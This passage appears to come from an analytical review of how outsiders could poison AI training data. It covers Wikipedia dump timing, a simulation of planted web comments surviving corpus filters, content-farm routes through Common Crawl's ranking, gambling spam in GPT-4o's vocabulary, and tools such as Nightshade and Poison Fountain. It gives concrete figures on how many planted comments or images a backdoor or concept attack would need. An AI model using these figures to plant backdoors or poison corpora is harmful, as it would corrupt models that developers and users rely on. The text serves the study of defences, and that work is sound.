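Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt much of its dump system, though its engineers give other reasons. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025), a ticket on the foundation's public task tracker, they say they want simpler code and more reliable exports. They describe neither a random order nor a holding period.

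The new exports work differently from the dumps that Carlini and colleagues timed. They draw on an internal copy of Wikipedia's content, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes a daily refresh of the table that holds the current version of every page. The text in an export therefore probably depends much more on when the table was last refreshed than on an article's ID number. The half-hour forecasting error doesn't apply to this system, and it is still unknown whether an outsider would find the new exports harder to predict.

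Wikimedia decided in January 2026 to publish these exports and stop the mid-month run, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The run due on 20 January didn't start, which surprised several people whose software relied on it. The change cuts the number of dumps an attacker could target from 24 a year to 12.

The Wikimedia Foundation now lists the old XML dumps as deprecated on its download page and directs users to the new exports. But an engineer explained on the ticket that this applies only to the full-history file and one of the files of current pages. The old system will keep producing the file of articles without their history, which is the obvious choice for anyone building a text corpus. Unless the engineers have also changed the order in which that system works, the timing of those snapshots remains about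 as predictable as it was in 2022, though they are now taken once a month instead of twice.

Each new export also comes with SHA-256 checksums, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records. Unlike the checksums for image lists, these don't stop the attack, because the malicious edit is already in the file when Wikimedia calculates the checksum.

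Wikimedia has done more to catch bad edits sooner. Its rule-based filters, which screen edits before they are saved, can now use a model's estimate of how likely an edit is to be reverted, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide AbuseFilter condition for revertrisk threshold*. This condition doesn't cover the creation of new pages. Wikimedia also extended the model to wikis that had no earlier tools of this kind for spotting damaging edits, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Assistance in Rolling out Revert Risk to wikis*. This may help some of the languages with few moderators that Carlini and colleagues had worried about.

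Customers of the commercial service get the same estimate with each revision. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* gives an example in which the model estimates a 74% chance that an edit will be reverted, and suggests that a customer could wait for the next revision before updating a dataset or model. Waiting would act as a holding period, but each customer has to choose it. Wikimedia Enterprise stresses in *What are Credibility Signals* that such data are not filters or judgements about which edits are good.

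## Simulated placement: do planted comments and advertisements survive into a corpus?

An outsider who wants to reach more of a corpus than Wikipedia supplies has to get text onto ordinary web pages. The outsider doesn't need to own the site, because many pages include readers' comments or let an advertising network fill part of the screen. But a lot of what appears on a web page never reaches a corpus. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how much of it does.

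HalfLife puts measured values into the formula for inclusion probability. The resulting probability was small but well above zero for comments and zero for advertisements.

### Comments planted in stored pages

Graf and colleagues worked on stored copies of web pages because posting on live websites could have harmed the sites or their users. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, found the comments that real visitors had left, and replaced them with planted question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction software and filters that Ettinger and colleagues had used for Dolma 3.

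The swap is realistic only if a new comment would appear in the same part of the page's code as the one it replaces. To check this, the researchers installed WordPress, by far the most common comment software in their data, on their own computers. With default settings, a program could post comments without logging in, and the comments appeared in the page's code and in the extracted text.

| Step | Share that gets through |
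|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of crawled pages |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters keep the page | 28.8% |
| English filters keep the page | 40.4% |
| The quality filter keeps the page | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 5.5%, so the whole chain comes to

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The 3.4% figure comes from searching each page's code for traces of comment software. The extraction software, Resiliparse, is meant to remove menus and other clutter, but it also removed 28% of the comments. The quality filter is a classifier with a different threshold for each topic.

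The simulated rules and English filters together passed 11.6% of the comment pages, similar to the roughly 15% of all documents that passed the corresponding steps when Ettinger and colleagues built Dolma 3. The effect of deduplication is harder to judge. It made no difference in the simulation, but the simulation used a sample of one crawl. Ettinger and colleagues removed 24% of their remaining documents as exact copies within single crawls and then another 43% as copies across crawls.

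The filters score the whole page, and a planted comment is only a small part of it. A page in Spanish, for example, fails the English filter regardless of the comments below it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant, though it is a drop of about a quarter.

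Dolma 3's tools are public, so an outsider could test a comment on them before posting it. To see whether this would help, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback. The comments made false factual claims, defamed public figures, or misstated which company had built a model. Rewriting didn't significantly increase the comments' survival, as one would expect if survival depends mostly on the page. This result is reassuring for developers who publish their pipelines.

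The filters don't test for truth, which is less reassuring. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia received a quality score about 300 times the pass mark. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran the output of anti-crawler tools through four public pipelines and likewise concluded that curation selects documents by format without checking whether their content is correct.

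### How many comments it would take

If picking any page at random from the crawl counts as an attempt, an outsider's chance of success is 0.13%, mostly because 96.6% of the pages have nowhere to comment. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a backdoor. To get that many pages into the corpus, this outsider would have to try about 190,000.

A comment on a suitable page has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of survival, so about 6,300 comments would be enough for about 250 to survive. A program would have to visit about 190,000 random pages to find that many with comment sections. The number of comments is a better guide to the effort than the number of pages, which Graf and colleagues emphasise and consider within reach of automated commenting. A person spending two minutes on each comment could post all 6,300 by hand in about 210 hours.

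Neither figure accounts for the crawler's timing. Common Crawl had already fetched every page in the sample, but a comment posted today gets into a corpus only if a later crawl fetches the page again while the comment is still there. The December 2025 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, of which 783 million had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*). The set of pages therefore changes between crawls, and if a later crawl fetched only half of the chosen pages in time, the outsider would need twice as many comments.

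The target of 250 may also be too low, since a 37-word comment on somebody else's page is probably a much smaller dose than a whole document written to create a backdoor. In their own training experiments, Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one brand over another, using doses as low as 0.001% of tokens. In a training mix the size of Olmo 3's, that is 59 million tokens, or 1.2 million comments of about 50 tokens each. An outsider would have to place around 30 million comments for that many to survive.

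### Forms that need no account

The 3.4% may include pages where visitors must log in before they can comment. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report that 84,429 (23%) of a separate set of 372,883 pages with comment software accepted comments without an account. If the same fraction applies to the 3.4%, only 0.77% of crawled pages have open forms. The inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%, and getting 250 pages into the corpus takes about 820,000 random attempts instead of 190,000. The outsider would still need to post only about 6,300 comments, provided that pages with open forms pass the filters as often as other comment pages.

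Alternatively, the 3.4% may already consist mostly of pages with open forms. The appendix count covers 100 of the 100,000 files in the December crawl, which would hold about 2.16 million pages at the average file size. That would mean 17% of crawled pages have comment software and 3.9% have open forms. The 17% is so far above the 3.4% that the two counts presumably define a comment page differently. Using 3.9% instead of 3.4% gives an inclusion probability of 0.15%, which matches the figure in the paper's introduction. Counting only open forms could therefore cut the estimate to a quarter or leave it about the same.

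Spam filters and human moderators matter more, and the study measured neither. A visitor can submit a comment through an open form, but the site may hold it for approval, delete it or block the sender. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that these protections don't show in a page's code and that their estimate may therefore be too high. If the protections stopped nine comments in ten, the outsider would have to submit 63,000 to get the same 250 pages, or 630,000 if they stopped 99 in 100. The true rate may well be in that range, but nobody can find out from stored pages.

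### What 0.13% is a share of

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But 0.13% is an upper limit, because it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl. For the December crawl alone, that would take comments on about 73 million pages, of which about 2.9 million would survive. An outsider who places 6,300 comments reaches about 0.00001% of the crawl.

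The comparison also understates the ceiling, because it sets a share of pages before filtering against a share of documents after it. The filters discard most other pages too. Dolma 3's rules and English filter kept 15% of documents, and Ettinger and colleagues then dropped the bottom 40% of each topic by quality, which left about 9% of the crawl, ignoring duplicates. If planted comments were on 0.13% of the crawl's pages and all of those pages survived, they would affect about 1.4% of the remaining documents. That is about twenty times Wikipedia's share, whereas the paper's comparison suggests twice.

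The ceiling is much lower when measured in tokens, because each comment is a small part of its page. Documents in the finished Olmo 3 mix average about 1,500 tokens, so 50-token comments on 1.4% of them would make up about 0.05% of the text. An outsider who commented on every page in the crawl that allows it would therefore contribute about as much text to the corpus as Wikipedia, which makes up 0.04% of the tokens.

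### Other extractors, other filters

Graf and colleagues used one pipeline, and the choice of extraction software alone could change their estimate a lot. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used extractors on the same Common Crawl pages and applied identical filters to all three outputs. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, 61% passed in only one.

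DCLM and Dolma 3 use Resiliparse to extract text, FineWeb uses trafilatura, and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. The 71.9% and 5.5% figures are therefore results for Resiliparse followed by Dolma 3's filters. A smaller share of short comments would probably survive jusText, which sorts blocks of text into content and clutter partly by their length.

Li and colleagues suggest that developers use several extractors and keep every page that survives in any version. This gave them up to 71% more tokens, or 58% more after another round of deduplication, with no loss on standard benchmarks. It would also give a planted comment several chances to enter the corpus.

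The simulation may match commercial developers' corpora even less closely, because their crawlers can differ from Common Crawl in which pages they visit, how often they return and what they keep. A crawler that visits popular discussion pages every day would pick up comments that a monthly crawl misses, including some that moderators later delete.

### Advertisements

Advertising looks like an easier way into a corpus than comments, since the outsider pays for the space. In programmatic advertising, automated auctions sell the space while a page loads, and the site's owner doesn't choose or approve each advertisement. Graf and colleagues looked for advertisements from more than 30 networks and exchanges, using the same crawl as for the comments.

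They found 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 pages, and none contained a text advertisement. Almost 93% were empty placeholders. Common Crawl saves the code that a site's server sends without running its scripts, so the auctions that would fill the slots never take place. Most of the other slots were impossible to classify, and 0.15% held image banners without text.

Some crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser and waited for the auctions to finish. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website. Browsers keep the contents of such a frame separate from the surrounding page, so the text did not become part of the page. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, but the researchers checked it by hand and found that advertisers had written none of it. Two-thirds consisted of topic suggestions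 that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray code.

The result is convincing for crawlers that take their text from a page's own code, because it follows from how the networks deliver advertisements. The study left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that advertisers buy directly from a site. Their text can be part of the page, but each site's owner has to agree to it, so it is hard to place on thousands of sites. A crawler that opened each frame separately, or read text from screenshots, might also collect advertisements.

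### Rewriting by a language model

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose and then train on the result, a step the 0.13% does not include. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, had a model turn 9.6 billion tokens of mathematical text into a 5.6-billion-token set for midtraining.

Graf and colleagues tested what rewriting does to planted text. They put four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed all the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then paraphrased every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and checked what was left. Another language model checked for the brand claims and the random characters.

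| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | the repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers paired with a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one brand is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting nearly always destroyed strings that had to stay exactly as they were, but it preserved meaning much better, because a model told to paraphrase a false claim in good English will usually do so. The harmful answers survived in 70% of the pages, even though the trigger meant to elicit them usually disappeared. Claims about brands survived in about two-thirds of the pages, but only about a third kept both the claim and the question-and-answer layout.

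At these rates, if a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an outsider would need about 9,700 comments on suitable pages, instead of 6,300, to get a plain-language claim into 250 of the rewritten pages. An attack that relies on an exact trigger or repetition would need between 95,000 and 630,000 comments. Backdoors are attacks of this kind and the source of the 250-document figure, so rewriting offers the most protection against the attacks that seem to need the fewest poisoned documents. A developer who kept the original pages alongside the rewritten ones would lose that protection.

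The test used one model and one instruction. Asking the rewriting model to leave out readers' comments or doubtful claims might remove much more, but Graf and colleagues did not try this.

### Defences

Graf and colleagues propose several defences but don't test them. The most direct is comment-aware extraction, which removes readers' comments before the text enters the corpus or puts them through separate, stricter filters. Common extractors already let users exclude comments. Trafilatura includes comment sections unless the user turns them off, according to its *With Python* guide, and the documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* function lists an option that controls whether comments count as main content.

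These switches work only if the software can tell where the comments begin. *No comments* (2021) describes a method in which a person inspects a site's code, notes the markers around its comments, and gives them to a program that cuts the comments out. Nobody could do this for each of the 36 million domains in a crawl. But WordPress appears on 85% of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues counted, so rules for a handful of systems would cover most comment pages. The computing cost should also be modest, since Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 running their filters over all 104 crawls. A comment filter would have to run earlier than theirs, though, while the page's code still shows which text is a comment.

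The larger drawback of removing comments is the loss of genuine discussion, which is all the content a forum has. Separate filters for comments avoid this. As a precedent, *Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier corpus in the same series, which excluded Reddit comments that were short, had few votes, or had been removed by moderators. The planted comments in the HalfLife simulation would have been too short to pass. But most websites don't publish votes, and an outsider can write longer comments.

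Another proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or to flag them for closer inspection. Based on the appendix figures, this would affect at most about 4% of crawled pages, but it would penalise every blog with an open form for what a few visitors might do. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat new comments as suspicious, but new comments are normal on any active page, so this would raise many false alarms. It also cannot work for pages that Common Crawl has visited only once, and 36% of the addresses in the December crawl were new.

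Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast a visitor can post, and use moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. These measures would lower the share of pages that accept planted text, and owners already have reason to adopt them because spam annoys their readers. WordPress accounts for 79% of the open forms in the appendix count, so a stricter default setting there could close more of them than any other single change, though only on sites whose owners adopted it.

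## Corpus inspections: how much content-farm material gets into training data

An outsider can publish on their own sites instead of in other people's comment sections. Content farms, which are sites or groups of sites that mass-produce pages mainly for search engines or crawlers to find, already do this on a large scale, usually for money. A farm's owner controls the whole page, so the filters score only the farm's own text, and no moderator can delete it. But a new site lacks the standing that a comment gets from the page it appears on.

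For many developers, that standing depends on Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues note that two widely used open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, consist entirely of its pages.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

A typical monthly capture by Common Crawl in early 2023 contained about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses, according to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by the organisation's main crawl engineer. The crawler therefore has to skip most of the addresses it finds.

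It keeps a database of known addresses and adds to it before each crawl. The additions come from links in the previous crawl, from a quick one-day crawl that starts at 40 million home pages, and from sitemaps, files in which site owners list their own pages. Nagel described the next step in answer to a question from Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Each address gets a score based on its site's rank. The score rises with each day since the last visit, and rises more if the crawler has never visited the address. It falls if the page was missing last time. The crawler takes the highest-scoring addresses until it reaches a limit for that host or domain. (A domain can contain many hosts, such as a blog and a shop under the same registered name.)

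So a new page has a small advantage, but the rank of its domain determines how many pages the crawler will take. The rank comes from harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl defines on its web graph page as

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over all other domains u,

where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path from domain u to domain v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds a half, and so on.

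A farm can't raise its rank much by linking its own domains to each other. In an invented example, 1,000 farm domains that all link to each other, with no links from outside, each score 999. In the same example, a new domain gets a link from one established site, and 10 million domains are three links away from that site. Those domains are four links away from the new one, and together they add 10 million × 1/4, or 2.5 million, to its score. Common Crawl prefers this measure to PageRank, Google's original ranking method, because artificial links distort it less.

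According to Nagel's slides, the top domains could have up to 35 million addresses each in 2022. A domain that ranked below 64 millionth place, or that the crawler had never seen, could have up to 1,000, with at most 800 on any one host. Most small sites have far fewer. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorted the domains in 71 crawls into six tiers by how well other sites link to them. In the two lowest tiers, which contain 99% of domains, the median was between 9 and 28 pages per domain.

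Common Crawl's crawler doesn't select pages for good writing. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a Common Crawl Foundation study of 5.65 million hosts, found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully the crawler had covered a host and the share of that host's pages that passed a strict quality filter. Common Crawl staff told Baack (2024), for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, that they leave judgements about content to the people who use the data, since a researcher studying hate speech, for example, needs the hate speech left in.

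Common Crawl makes an exception for spam, because a network of interlinked junk sites can trap its crawler. In October 2017 the crawler collected 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from 70,000 domains in one such network. Links revealed another 250,000 domains. Common Crawl responded by limiting how many subdomains it visits per domain and by trying to detect and block the worst clusters. Its staff also intervene by hand. The 56 million pages are equal in number to about 0.02% of the unfiltered documents that Ettinger and colleagues started with for Olmo 3.

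### Old domains and new ones

Common Crawl calculates its ranks from three months of crawls and uses them to steer the next three. A newly registered domain therefore starts with the lowest limits and keeps them until the crawler finds links to it on other sites and Common Crawl recalculates the ranks. Someone who registers a lapsed domain starts with a larger allowance for new pages, because other sites still link to the previous owner's pages.

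That advantage probably lasts a while, because hosts' ranks change slowly. Ostendorff compared ranks in one release of the link data with ranks in releases up to 15 months later and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, reached a compatible result by measuring how many domains reappear from one crawl to another and how fast the total number of distinct domains grows. No single turnover rate explained both measurements, but a model with two groups did. In that model, about 40% of domains form a permanent core that every crawl includes, and the rest come and go. They attribute the core largely to links.

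Neither study followed domains that had changed owners, so the advantage of an old domain is an inference from how the crawler works, and its size is unknown. A lapsed domain also loses rank as other sites clean up their dead links, and a good rank helps only with collection. Ostendorff mentions that the DCLM team tried sorting documents by PageRank when choosing training data and found that no group did better than a random sample, so they had little reason to use rank as a filter.

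### How much the filters discard

The best argument against content farms as a route into training data is that developers discard most of the web. Visokay and colleagues found that 42% of the page captures in their 71 crawls had no readable text or less than 500 characters of main text. Ettinger and colleagues kept just under 4% of their original documents. About 4% of the pages from the typical host in the well-covered majority passed the GneissWeb filter, which Ostendorff used as a measure of quality.

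A blocklist contains only sites that somebody has already reported, so it misses new farms. Duplicate removal should work better against farms, since many of them publish the same template thousands of times, but the published counts don't separate farmed duplicates from repeat captures of ordinary pages.

Quality classifiers do most of the remaining filtering. These small models are trained to recognise text that resembles a reference collection, and their results differ from one classifier to another. Ostendorff found that the scores of two classifiers from Nemotron-CC, another corpus built from Common Crawl, correlated at more than 0.5 with GneissWeb's judgements, while the DCLM classifier's scores correlated at −0.06. A content farm that one developer filters out may therefore get into another's corpus.

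About half of the variation in these scores is between hosts, so a few pages give a fair idea of the rest of a site. Ostendorff suggests sampling three pages from each host and then fetching more from the hosts that score well. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as treating all hosts equally. The method would collect less crude spam but more from any content farm with well-written pages, because the classifiers don't check whether a text is true.

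To estimate roughly how crawl limits and filters combine, suppose somebody builds 1,000 new sites, the crawler takes 20 pages from each, and 4% of those pages pass the filters. That leaves 800 documents, or 0.000008% of the 9.7 billion web documents in Dolma 3. If every site reached the 2022 limit of 1,000 pages, 40,000 documents would survive, or 0.0004%. Both shares are tiny, but even 800 documents is more than three times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. The 4% is the least reliable figure because it describes ordinary hosts. Farmed pages could pass the filters much less often, and polished ones could pass more often.

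### From C4 to the gambling phrases in GPT-4o

The removal rates suggest that little spam should be left in a finished corpus, and researchers have checked. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early audit, examined what the filters had left in C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a filtered version of Common Crawl. Alphabet, Google's parent company, released C4, and many developers reused it. C4's makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. Baack notes that this list, which targets pornography, also removed harmless pages by and about LGBTQ people. The audit is mostly of historical interest now that learned classifiers do much of the filtering, but the word list is a good example of a filter that is strict about one kind of content and lets others through.

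Its multilingual counterpart, mC4, let a lot of spam through. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, estimated that spam, mostly for pornography and gambling, makes up 3.1% of the Chinese text in mC4. A manual check of the same material gave 2.1%. They also describe a page in mC4 from an ordinary Chinese news site, where one gambling phrase appears 67 times above and below a normal article. So some of the spam is on other people's pages rather than on content farms, as with the planted comments that Graf and colleagues simulated.

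Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not published. Its vocabulary is public, however, and gives some evidence about the text it was built from. To build a vocabulary, a developer usually starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. A long phrase becomes a token only if it occurs very often in the text.

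GPT-4o's vocabulary has more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters. A panel of six experts judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be polluted, including 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content. Later OpenAI models up to GPT-5 use the same vocabulary. The same kind of count found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary, and the rates for Chinese developers' vocabularies were 1% for Qwen and 0.17% for DeepSeek. These percentages apply only to long Chinese tokens, which make up under 1% of GPT-4o's vocabulary, and don't directly measure the share of spam in the training text.

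Zhang and colleagues estimated that share from the order of the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, since frequent tokens come earlier in a vocabulary than rare ones. They built vocabularies from open datasets, measured how frequency falls with position, and applied the relationship to GPT-4o. The name of a Japanese adult-film actress is a single token at position 185,946, which suggests that it makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. On Common Crawl pages that contain the name, it makes up roughly one part in 6,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate that such pages make up about 0.5% of the Chinese text.

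As a check, Zhang and colleagues mixed pages of this kind into the Pile, an open English-language corpus, at a rate of 0.5%. The name then became a token at position 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The check is less conclusive because the paper describes the 0.5% in one place as a share of all the training data and in another as a share of the Chinese part, which is presumably much smaller. They call the result speculation and say they cannot verify it.

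The 0.5% is safest as an estimate for the text used to build GPT-4o's vocabulary, which may differ from the text the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues assume that the spam was in the pretraining corpus, but a developer can build the vocabulary from one collection and train the model on a better-filtered one. GPT-4o behaves somewhat as if that had happened. It could explain only 44% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88% of normal ones, and could repeat only 54%, compared with 96%. Earlier researchers had found the same kind of failure with tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but almost absent from its training text. Zhang and colleagues think instead that the model saw the phrases in pretraining but not afterwards.

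The vocabulary is good evidence that commercial spam can get into a leading developer's data without anyone aiming it there, since its publishers presumably wanted customers and search traffic. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider could get a chosen message in. Inspections find the spam that survived, but nobody knows how many pages the spammers published, so the probability of inclusion can't be calculated. These phrases also became tokens only because sites repeated them on an enormous scale, which a single campaign might not manage.

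The spam also gave its publishers no influence over the model. GPT-4o's behaviour changed only when a user typed one of the polluted phrases. It then tended to produce nonsense or other polluted phrases, which doesn't amount to recommending a casino.

### Machine-written pages

Language models have made it much easier to fill a content farm with text that isn't copied. Visokay and colleagues estimated how much of Common Crawl now contains text that a language model wrote or revised. They sampled 5.1 million pages from crawls between January 2019 and August 2026 and ran them through automatic detectors, which make many mistakes. Because almost no web text came from language models before 2022, they used the early crawls to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, then corrected for that error rate.

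The estimated share was about 24% of pages in August 2026, up from almost nothing before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Best-linked domains | 11.6% |
| Least-linked domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
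| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

Common Crawl's preference for well-linked sites therefore keeps out some machine-written text, but not most of it. The two lowest tiers of domains hold about 70% of the pages and account for nearly four-fifths of the increase.

Visokay and colleagues measured the crawl before filtering, so the share in a finished corpus could be higher or lower. Rules against short, repetitive or badly formatted pages may well raise it by removing clumsy human writing more often than fluent machine writing. Corpora such as Dolma 3 combine crawls from many years, including years when there was hardly any such text, which would tend to lower it. The study's definition also leaves out pages produced by older translation software, so the 24% figure does not cover all machine-made text.

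The figure doesn't measure content farms either, because a small business that asks a chatbot to tidy up its home page counts the same as a farm with thousands of invented articles. The least-linked domains include those of dog walkers, hair salons and a pizza restaurant. The detectors also can't distinguish farms run for advertising money from those run to spread a message. Researchers need evidence about the publisher to do that, as they have for the Pravda network.

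## Protest poisoning by artists and site owners: laboratory tests and traces in web archives

Most people who openly feed misleading material to web crawlers are artists and website owners who object to developers training on their work without permission or payment. They also publish their tools, so researchers can test the tools in the laboratory and look for their output in web archives.

### Why opt-outs don't satisfy them

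Site owners usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 10.6% of the million most-visited websites, and about a quarter of the top thousand, barred OpenAI's GPTBot entirely in September 2025. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. Chang and He (2025) argue in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* that a company may enter a contract when its crawler reads the file and then fetches the site's pages, but they accept that only litigation could settle this.

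The complaint that AI companies ignore opt-outs is partly right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which some crawlers did not.

Blocking a crawler doesn't remove the pages it has already collected, even if it obeys the block. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb chosen for its educational value. In samples of its text from before 2024, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% came from pages that their domains barred Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025. Chatbots that retrieve web content have a similar problem. Seiden and colleagues built 20 websites that showed different details to each visiting crawler, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites to identify which crawlers had supplied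 their information. Once the content had been indexed, blocking the crawlers or taking the site offline mostly failed to keep it out of the answers.

### What the tools do

| Tool | Released | What the crawler collects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 2023 | Artworks with faint alterations | Stop others from copying an artist's style |
| Nightshade | 2024 | Pictures with faint alterations | Teach a model the wrong meaning of a word |
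| Nepenthes, Iocaine | 2025 | Endless generated pages | Waste the crawler's time |
| AI Labyrinth | 2025 | Decoy pages without false content | Waste the crawler's time |
| Poison Fountain | Around the start of 2026 | Plausible text and code with errors | Damage models trained on it |

Someone can imitate an artist's style by fine-tuning an existing image generator (training it a little further) on 10 or 20 of the artist's works. Glaze protects an artist against this kind of copying by altering the works so that the generator picks up a different style. Its developers released it free in March 2023, and by June artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times, according to *Glaze* (2023).

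Nightshade, from the same research group at the University of Chicago, attacks the image generator itself and would affect everyone who uses that generator. By 2025 people had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler tarpits, which answer unwanted crawlers with an endless supply of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang et al.) describes how they work. Nepenthes sends its pages slowly and writes them with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the few words before it, so a phrase may look normal while the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages are little more than titles and links.

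Zhang and colleagues tested how a tarpit affects a crawler by running a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. It finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine it found more than four new addresses for every page it fetched, and when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. Only the crawler's own limits would end such a visit, and Common Crawl has such limits.

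Poison Fountain is a service that generates new faulty text or code each time a crawler requests it. Volunteers configure their websites to forward crawlers' requests to the service. Its makers want to sabotage AI models. They work for major American AI companies, according to a January 2026 Futurism article that repeated a report in The Register. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that they were encouraged by research showing that a small amount of poison can work.

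AI Labyrinth, from the web-security company Cloudflare, resembles a tarpit but keeps false statements out of its decoy pages. A decoy page that ends up in a corpus takes up space without adding false information.

TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes a new typeface that people can read normally but that text scrapers collect as nonsense.

### How Nightshade works

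Nightshade relies on image generators learning each concept from a small part of their training data. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which then had 600 million images. More than 92% of the nouns were each linked to fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%). An attacker who wants to change what a model draws for one word therefore has to outweigh only the images linked to that word.

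The first method tried was to pair captions about one thing with pictures of another, such as dog captions with cat pictures. It took 500 to 1,000 images per concept, and a filter that compares pictures with captions caught most of them.

Nightshade instead starts with a real photograph of a dog and a caption that matches it. It generates a typical picture of a cat, then makes small changes to the dog photograph until a model's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, gives it nearly the same numbers as the cat. In symbols, it looks for the change δ that makes

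D(F(x + δ), F(a)) as small as possible, while the visible size of δ stays below p.

Here x is the dog photograph, a is the cat picture, F is the encoder, D measures the distance between two encodings, and p limits how noticeable the change to the photograph is. A person still sees a dog, but a model trained on many such pictures starts to produce cats when prompted for dogs.

Shan and colleagues tested this on 121 objects and art styles. They trained one model from scratch on a million images and updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with 100,000 new images each. They counted the attack as successful when a classifier labeled a generated picture as something other than what the prompt named. Clean models produced such mismatches less than 8% of the time. Fifty altered images raised the rate to 70–80%. In SDXL, the rate was 85% with 100 images aimed at a concept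 and 96% with 200.

The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", but it hardly affected unrelated concepts. After a model poisoned with 500 images had trained on 200,000 clean images, the attack still worked 84% of the time.

The paper's headline figure of fewer than 100 images per concept depends on these set-ups. In an update of 100,000 images, 100 altered ones are 0.1% of the data. When Shan and colleagues gave the model trained from scratch more clean images of a concept, the number of altered images needed rose in proportion, at about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, 100 altered images are enough for a concept with up to 5,000 clean images. Poisoning a concept with 240,000 clean images would take about 4,800, and poisoning "dog", which appears in about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions, would take about 12,000. Even 12,000 images are a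 tiny share of the dataset, but they are far more than one artist's portfolio.

Artists would presumably also have to agree on their targets. In the tests, every altered image of a concept pushed the model towards the same wrong concept, because images that push it in different directions partly cancel each other out. Shan and colleagues suggest that companies could coordinate, with Disney poisoning "Cinderella" and others poisoning "Mermaid".

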